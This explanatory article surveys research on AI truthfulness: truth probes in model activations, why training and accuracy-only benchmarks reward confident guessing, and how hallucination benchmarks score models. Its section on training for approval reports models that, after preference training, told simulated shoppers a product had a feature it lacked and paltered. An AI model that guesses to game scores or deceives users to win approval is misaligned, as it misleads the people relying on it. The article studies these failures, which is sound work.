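3. Fit p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If this works, w is called the truth direction.
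4. Test the probe on statements that it was not fitted to, and then on new topics and new wordings.
5. Change h by moving it along w, and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h has only two entries and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For "The capital of Australia is Canberra", let h be (1.5, 0.5). Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p = 0.88. With Sydney in place of Canberra, let h be (0.2, 0.9). Then w·h + b = −1 and p = 0.27, so the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

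The fifth step adds 0.6w to the Sydney vector, which becomes (1.4, 0.3). The probe now gives 0.88 for this sentence too. This increase is expected because moving h along w always raises p. A change in the model's own behaviour would be informative, for example if it now answered "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true.

Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A figure near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

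A probe might create the pattern it appears to find. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the trained weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with random ones. On statements about the classes of animals, four types of probe then reached an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation came from the model's training. True sentences about animals are probably also more common in the training text than false ones, so the direction may represent how common a sentence is rather than whether it is true.

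### From a board game to truth directions

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The network was given only lists of moves, without the board, but probes could recover from its activations which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different position, the predicted moves mostly became the legal moves for that position. The original probes had to be non-linear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if its labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so a probe can miss information because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

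The Othello network is good evidence that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the situation they describe. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board position exactly and the training data contained no illegal moves. Sentences about Australia don't determine its capital with that certainty, and some of them are wrong.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) summarises early work on detecting truth from language models' activations. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Burns and colleagues did something similar without labelling statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark reported that activations for true and false statements separate along a straight line, and that the same direction separates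 them for other topics and sentence structures.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed when the statements contained "not". This matters because a probe might respond only to whether the two names in a statement belong together. Such a probe would correctly label "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Paris is in Australia" false, but it would wrongly label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false.

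Bao and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with probes to the models being probed. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This is encouraging, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which only requires doing better than chance.

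Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. A researcher who tested only plain statements at an early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the probe had found truth.

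Their result also changes how to read a 2024 paper by Bürger and colleagues, which found two truth-related directions, one that reverses when the sentence contains "not" and one that stays the same. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, the two directions account for about equal shares of the truth-related variation. The reversing direction dominates in earlier layers and the stable one in later layers, so layer 12 is apparently halfway through the model's computation.

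### Harder claims and different wording

Much of the evidence for truth directions comes from simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Poulis and colleagues tested probes on progressively harder claims. A probe that worked on single facts also worked on "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training a probe to count on lists of two cities did not help. It reached only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes also did well on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but progressively worse with two and three.

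The truth direction can also change with the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Adding the question sometimes helped probes transfer between tasks. With the question added, a probe trained on two-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96.

Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so a low score on a hard sum has two possible explanations. The model may work out the result but represent its correctness in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or it may never work out the result, leaving nothing for the probe to detect. Anyone who repeats the test should first check that the model can do the sums.

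In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of claims without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also trained a new probe on each altered version, so unfamiliar text alone could not explain a poor result.

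The measure of how unusual a statement had become was its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss on the statement. With the original wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation declined as perplexity rose, and it declined at nearly the same rate for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. With a non-linear probe, the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, was the most fragile. Translation reduced the separation more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest, while negation barely reduced it.

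When the researchers trained a new probe on sentences with "not", it worked, so the model does represent the truth of such sentences. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" may fail on them because it uses the wrong direction in the model's activations, which is consistent with the earlier failures.

Haller and colleagues conclude that what these models learn about truth is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. That is a fair conclusion from the rearranged sentences, since a system that used truth the way a careful writer does would not lose track of it when the word order changed. The typos are less clear evidence, because a misspelled name can remove the information that decides whether the statement is true.

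### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Many probes classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, regard this as one of three flawed assumptions in earlier work. The second is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered the name "Bissau" has no basis for representing it as false. The third is that the truth signal is at the final token, even though "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true or false at the word "Latvia", before the period.

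They built a probe that doesn't make these assumptions. It examines every token and tests separately for signs that the statement is true, false or neither. It reports more than one label when the prediction is uncertain. For statements that are neither true nor false, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

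The older two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The new probe classified them as a separate category, and it transferred better to other topics. Asking the models directly was also unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. One Qwen model, for example, answered "false" far too often.

The new probe's directions for true and false were also almost fully separate, rather than opposite ends of one axis. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on the same axis and 2 would mean they are fully separate.

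The meaning of the third signal is less certain. All the statements in that class contain made-up names, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words rather than a lack of support for the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the invented statements need further validation. A better test would use claims that the model knows nothing about but that concern well-known people or places. The research on names suggests that the difference between an unfamiliar name and an unfamiliar claim matters.

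### Circuits that recognise names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

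They scored each direction by how often it was active on unknown names minus how often it was active on known ones. A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To avoid picking a direction that detected only obscure basketball players, they ranked directions by their lowest score across the four types of name. The best ones worked for all four types. One responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

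These directions also affected what the model wrote. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer a question about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name direction had a smaller effect on refusals, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

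The researchers found the directions in the base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, next-token prediction produced a signal for recognising names, and post-training then connected it to saying "I don't know". The signal also affects how the model recalls facts. Strengthening the unknown-name direction makes the model attend less to the name at the point where it would normally retrieve facts about it.

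*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traces the internal steps behind particular outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reports a similar mechanism. The paper describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. When these circuits misfire, the model can hallucinate. A blog review of the paper explains that the model declines to answer by default, and that a familiar name such as Michael Jordan switches this default off. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can do the same even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

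The Karpathy case shows the limit of this signal, which reflects how familiar the name is rather than whether the whole claim is true. "Michael Jordan was born in 1863" contains a very familiar name but is false. A model that answers whenever it recognises the name will get well-known facts right but make up obscure details about famous people.

### Having the information and using it

A probe is a classifier separate from the model. If it works, the model's activations contain enough information to separate true statements from false ones, but later layers may not use this information to choose words. The information could be a by-product of other computations. Several of Laubrock's base models, for example, did not use what their activations contained.

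In most of these experiments, the model reads a complete sentence, which the probe then classifies. But a model that has written "The capital of Australia is" has to choose the next word before there is a complete claim to judge. Success on finished sentences therefore doesn't show that the model has a truth signal early enough to use it when it writes.

The fifth step of the procedure is meant to close this gap. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut each sentence off before the word that decides its truth, as in "The city of Riga is in". They moved the activation along the truth direction, first forwards and then backwards, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word and of a random word of the same length. The random word is needed because moving the activation might make all words more or less likely.

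Suppose, with invented figures, that the forward push changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and the backward push by −0.4, while the random word changes by +0.3 and −0.3. The effect specific to the correct word is

(0.5 − (−0.4)) − (0.3 − (−0.3)) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this quantity by the scatter in the data to compare models. Averaged over 48 combinations of model and topic, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for a simple probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe based on Bürger and colleagues' method reached 0.41, even though it transferred poorly to other topics. A probe's accuracy as a detector and its influence on the output are therefore separate properties, and a tester has to measure both.

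This is evidence that some truth directions can influence which word comes next, but it covers only short factual sentences. It also comes from experiments in which researchers changed the model's activations, and the model may behave differently when it runs undisturbed. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, added vectors about twice as long as the activation vector. Removing a direction is a better test of normal use, because a model that relies on the direction should do worse without it. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction for unknown names, the model refused less often. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth directions only by adding to the activation.

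A more convincing experiment would use questions that most people get wrong, so that the true answer is not the most common one. The researchers would first check that a probe picks out the true answer across different wordings. They would then remove the direction the probe uses and test whether the model gave fewer true answers but was still as fluent and as good at other tasks. If accuracy fell only on these questions, the model would have been using a signal for truth and not just for what people usually write.

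Even then, the model might use the signal for something other than accuracy. A model writing a novel about an Australia governed from Sydney may need to represent that the real capital is Canberra, and so may a model that has learned to tell users what they want to hear.

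## Why training produces confident falsehoods

Models whose activations separate true statements from false ones still write false ones confidently. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to write plausible sentences even on subjects where its training text gave it no information. Developers then judge the model by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know". Preference training can also lead a model to write something false even when it has the correct information.

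### From writing sentences to classifying them

Writing correctly is in a sense harder than recognising what is correct, because a model that writes only correct sentences must in effect have rejected all the incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They divide a set of plausible texts into V, the valid ones, which include "I don't know", and E, the errors. They make the generous assumption that the training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

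They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked from E at random. Any base model can do this task without more training. It computes p̂(x), the probability that it would generate text x, and labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Someone who picked an error at random would pick any particular one with probability 1/|E|, so the rule accepts only texts that the model is more likely to produce than that. If err_iiv is the share of items that the rule labels wrongly, then

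err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small for questions with few right answers and many wrong ones. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake separately. Each error the rule accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the task. For the second kind, let m be the total probability, in the training distribution, of the valid texts the rule rejects. These texts make up m/2 of the task. The model gives all texts below the threshold a total probability of at least m − δ. Each valid text among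 them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones total at most |V|/|E|. The errors below the threshold therefore have a total probability of at least m − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two results gives the bound.

Ana Novak's birthday, which is missing from the training text, shows how close the bound can be to a model's actual error rate. If "I don't know" is excluded as an answer, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

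If the model always writes "I don't know" instead, it never makes an error. The theorem still holds because δ is now 1, since the model gives all its probability to a reply that never appears in this example's training distribution. A model can therefore avoid errors on unknowable facts only by being badly calibrated in this sense.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gives the texts above the threshold too much total probability, slightly scaling down their probabilities lowers the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this scaling has size δ, so δ must be close to zero when training reaches a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. They cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

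### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person whom no other sentence mentions. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

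Birthdays that appear only once indicate how many others are missing, although a model could memorise those birthdays themselves. If 20% of the birthday sentences so far are about someone mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday sentences will be about someone new. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation. A base model that gives dates for these new people can only guess, and its guesses will nearly always be wrong.

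The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday sentences, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then sr is 0.20, 2/364 is about 0.005 and the third term is about 0.015. If δ is 0, the error rate is at least 18%. With only 1 million sentences and the same singleton rate, the third term would be 0.118 and the minimum error rate about 8%. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a base model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong, is therefore an approximation for very large corpora. They also prove that a simple calibrated model can come close to the minimum. With 100 million sentences, a model that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses the others has an error rate of at most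 20.1%.

These percentages apply when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A model would make fewer errors on a quiz about celebrities and more on one about people known only from a local obituary.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A base model learns from these examples how often writers decline to answer a question, but the writers declined because of gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

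### Where the theory fits and where it strains

Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee any errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that references to books and articles fit less well. Web pages, CVs and other articles repeat a publication's details, so its singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be right, but it explains the errors by a weak model instead of missing facts, and a theory that allows either explanation is hard to refute. They do report that later experiments largely confirm the relationship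 between singleton rate, calibration and errors.

Weak models are one source of error. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. When it reaches "completely out of", it can no longer use whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If the two openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 has similar trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts correctly. False training text, such as sentences that name Sydney as Australia's capital, adds further errors that the bound leaves out because it assumes clean data.

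*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit of the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, an earlier and simpler version of this work. In that version, a fact is whatever the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 theorem lets the theorist choose which texts count as errors, so they can be the false ones. The proof is the same for any other choice, such as misspellings, so the theorem has no bearing on whether a model represents truth. It only shows what happens when a model cannot tell valid texts from errors.

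### Why guessing wins

Post-training removes many of a base model's errors, including some common misconceptions, but assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but instead of answering "I don't know", ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

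Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even picking a random date when asked for someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than not answering. Under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best policy, whatever the model believes about the answer.

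Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it scores 600 and makes no errors. If it guesses instead, it averages 640 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, so a ranking by accuracy places it above a model that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other one, WildBench, has a grading scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details. In Kalai and colleagues' post on OpenAI's website, results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the same pattern in real models:

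| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and the model they release. The 2026 paper illustrates how this could lead a developer to reject an improvement. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The table shows both sets of results. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published.

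| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers responding to it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can encourage guessing more directly. If the checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so the model learns to guess.

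### Training on approval

In Kalai and colleagues' account, a model guesses because it lacks the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that had the answer in front of them. They adopted Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth and tried to measure it with a "bullshit index". For each statement, they recorded the model's belief b, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its explicit claim, "true" or "false". The index depends on how strongly the claims correlate with the beliefs:

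BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that the claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

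Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, perhaps because the user would like it to be, the index rises to 0.35. A model that reversed all four of the original claims would also have an index of 0.01, because a systematic liar's claims still depend on what it believes, but r would be negative instead of positive. The index is undefined for a model that claims everything is true, which is a gap in a measure meant to detect models that say whatever pleases the user.

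The main experiment simulated a shop in which a user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a table of product features. Liang and colleagues varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unspecified. They compared small Llama models before and after preference training aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

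After this training, the bullshit index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). When the table gave no information about the feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Evaluators liked the new answers better and gave more than 80% of them the top rating. The training also increased paltering, or making true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also became more harmful, with its estimated damage to the user's purchase decisions nearly doubling.

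The false claims are most telling when the table showed that the feature was missing, because ignorance cannot explain them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. Their measure of belief does not fully establish this, because it is the probability of the first token of the model's reply to a multiple-choice question, so their index compares two kinds of output. A probe of the model's activations would be better evidence that it still represented the feature as missing.

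The size of the effect probably also depends on the setting. The simulated shop rewards claims that a customer cannot check before buying. On two other sets of tests, about general advice and politics, the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked increased by only about 4% to 10%. People often disagreed about which answers contained such language, although the AI judge that scored the answers usually matched the majority. Preference training can also improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that preference training encourages falsehoods when raters like them and cannot detect them.

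### Is error inevitable?

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, makes hallucination inevitable. It describes these models as "coherence engines" that produce statistically plausible text and have no mechanism for tying claims to evidence. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. A program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. A transformer that learned to abstain on every question would not hallucinate either, so the design alone cannot make hallucination inevitable. In a December 2025 talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce errors to zero.

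It is less clear that a broadly useful model could do this. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output. A useful model also has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it should decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that this can be easier than answering correctly: a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. A model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and such estimates can be wrong. The name-recognition circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could trigger an answer when the model had learned the name but not the fact.

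### Would people accept "I don't know"?

A model that declined half of all questions might lose its users, even if it was rarely wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate probably exaggerates this risk, because SimpleQA's questions cover obscure details that few users need. In the experiment with repeated answers, which gives a better idea of the trade-off, the four models avoided between about two and four wrong answers for each right one they lost. Most people would accept that when asking about the load limit of a lift, but perhaps not when looking for pub quiz ideas.

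In the simulated shop, when the table didn't list the feature, the original Llama-3-8b abstained, responding that it didn't know, in 62.3% of cases. After training for satisfaction, it abstained in 9.7%. If ordinary users reward answers as those evaluators did, a company that trains on their ratings will train its model to abstain less often. But the evaluators were rating a shopping assistant, and users who have acted on a false answer may value honesty more the next time.

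### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main benchmarks, for example by deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. They think separate hallucination tests have too little influence because abstaining lowers a model's score on almost every accuracy test, and those tests easily outweigh one new test that rewards it. By contrast, they say, a single test can discourage a model from beginning replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests.

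Kalai and colleagues make a good argument for changing the main benchmarks, but their results suggest that current models would need more than new instructions. In some runs, the researchers told the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as deducting 3 or 9 points for a wrong one. The models abstained more often when the reward was higher, but without the safeguard they still guessed so much that all four would have scored better by never answering. To improve, they would have to get better at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. As the researchers acknowledge, users also rarely say how certain they want an answer to be. A model that abstains well when a test states the scoring rule may therefore not do so in ordinary use.

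Changing the benchmarks would also not fix the problem in the simulated shop. A benchmark can penalize only the errors that its answer key reveals, but preference training rewards answers that nobody has checked. So a developer could adopt every proposed benchmark change and still train a model to tell customers that a product has the feature they want.

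## Measuring factual accuracy in short answers and long texts

A developer who wants a model to make fewer false claims needs a score that goes down when the model guesses. For questions with one short answer, the main choice is how many points to deduct for a wrong answer. An essay has no single answer to mark, so testers split it into separate claims and check each one.

### How large the penalty should be

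Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct points for wrong answers raises the question of how many to deduct. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, then k/(1 + k) has to equal t, and solving for k gives

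k = t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score from answering simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. The table shows how an answer with a 60% chance of being right fares under different thresholds.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
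| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The confidence threshold for answering should depend on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong load limit for a lift does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty for a wrong answer should be nine times the reward for a right one, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model also has to estimate its chances of being right correctly. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 40% of the time will answer under a 50% threshold and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Testers can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same questions under several thresholds. If it answers at 50% and 75% but declines at 90%, its implied confidence is between 75% and 90%, which testers can compare with how often such answers are right.

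### The same answers, three different rankings

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that uses the rule with a threshold of 50%, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The benchmark measures what models can recall without looking anything up, and reports three figures:

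- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part;
- a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions. The last column shows how many of the answers a model gives are wrong, which matters to someone who has just received an answer.

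| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 5 | 47% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 30 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% | 0 | 50% |

Each model ranks first on one of the benchmark's three measures. Model A has the highest accuracy because it guesses. Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate because it declines to answer almost every question, although half of the answers it gives are wrong. Model B has the best net score and is the one most people would want to use.

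Very different models can also get the same net score. A model that never answers gets 0, like C, and so does a model with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. B's lead over A also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.29 points (a threshold of 22%), A would score higher. If it were more than 4 points (a threshold of 80%), B would score lower than a model that never answered.

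The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 30 of the 50 questions it had declined, it would have 70 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to 33% with no extra errors, because the number of questions it failed to answer correctly would fall from 60 to 30. Partial answers count in the denominator but not as errors, so a model can lower its rate by giving a partial answer instead of a wrong one. A report on a model should therefore include the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can calculate the figure they need.

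### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience* and called the result version 1.1. Most models score lower on the new version, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on version 1.1 with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

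Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or 69%. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. This is a less extreme version of the contrast between A and B. Few people could choose Carbon at that point because Google had released it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

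*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes its figure to Artificial Analysis, whose own figure for Carbon was 11%. Voss probably confused Carbon with Argon, another Gemini model, whose rate was 4%.

Models have improved a great deal on the original questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. That lead means little, because a different set of 6,000 questions could easily move a score by 2 points.

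MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in the September ranking, at 1%. Judging by its name, it has only about a billion parameters, so it probably stores few of the facts needed to answer the questions. It may be a real case of model C, but we can't tell from its hallucination rate alone.

AA-Omniscience has an advantage over a separate hallucination test because it is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index of model ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Kalai and colleagues worried that separate hallucination tests would have too little influence. Because AA-Omniscience counts toward the index, a developer who wants a high general ranking loses points when its model guesses.

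### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Any score of this kind assumes that the answer key is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known set of very hard questions written for experts. The review found 16 questions whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 problems correctly would match the key on only 83, giving it an accuracy of 84% and a net score of 68. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because the other 16 answers would all count as wrong and it would have declined nothing. A hallucination rate becomes less reliable as accuracy rises, because errors in the key make up a growing share of the questions not marked correct.

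The reviewed questions needed several steps of physical reasoning, and answer keys for plain facts probably contain fewer mistakes. Test builders can still guard against mistakes by rechecking by hand any question on which several strong models give the same answer, but not the one in the key.

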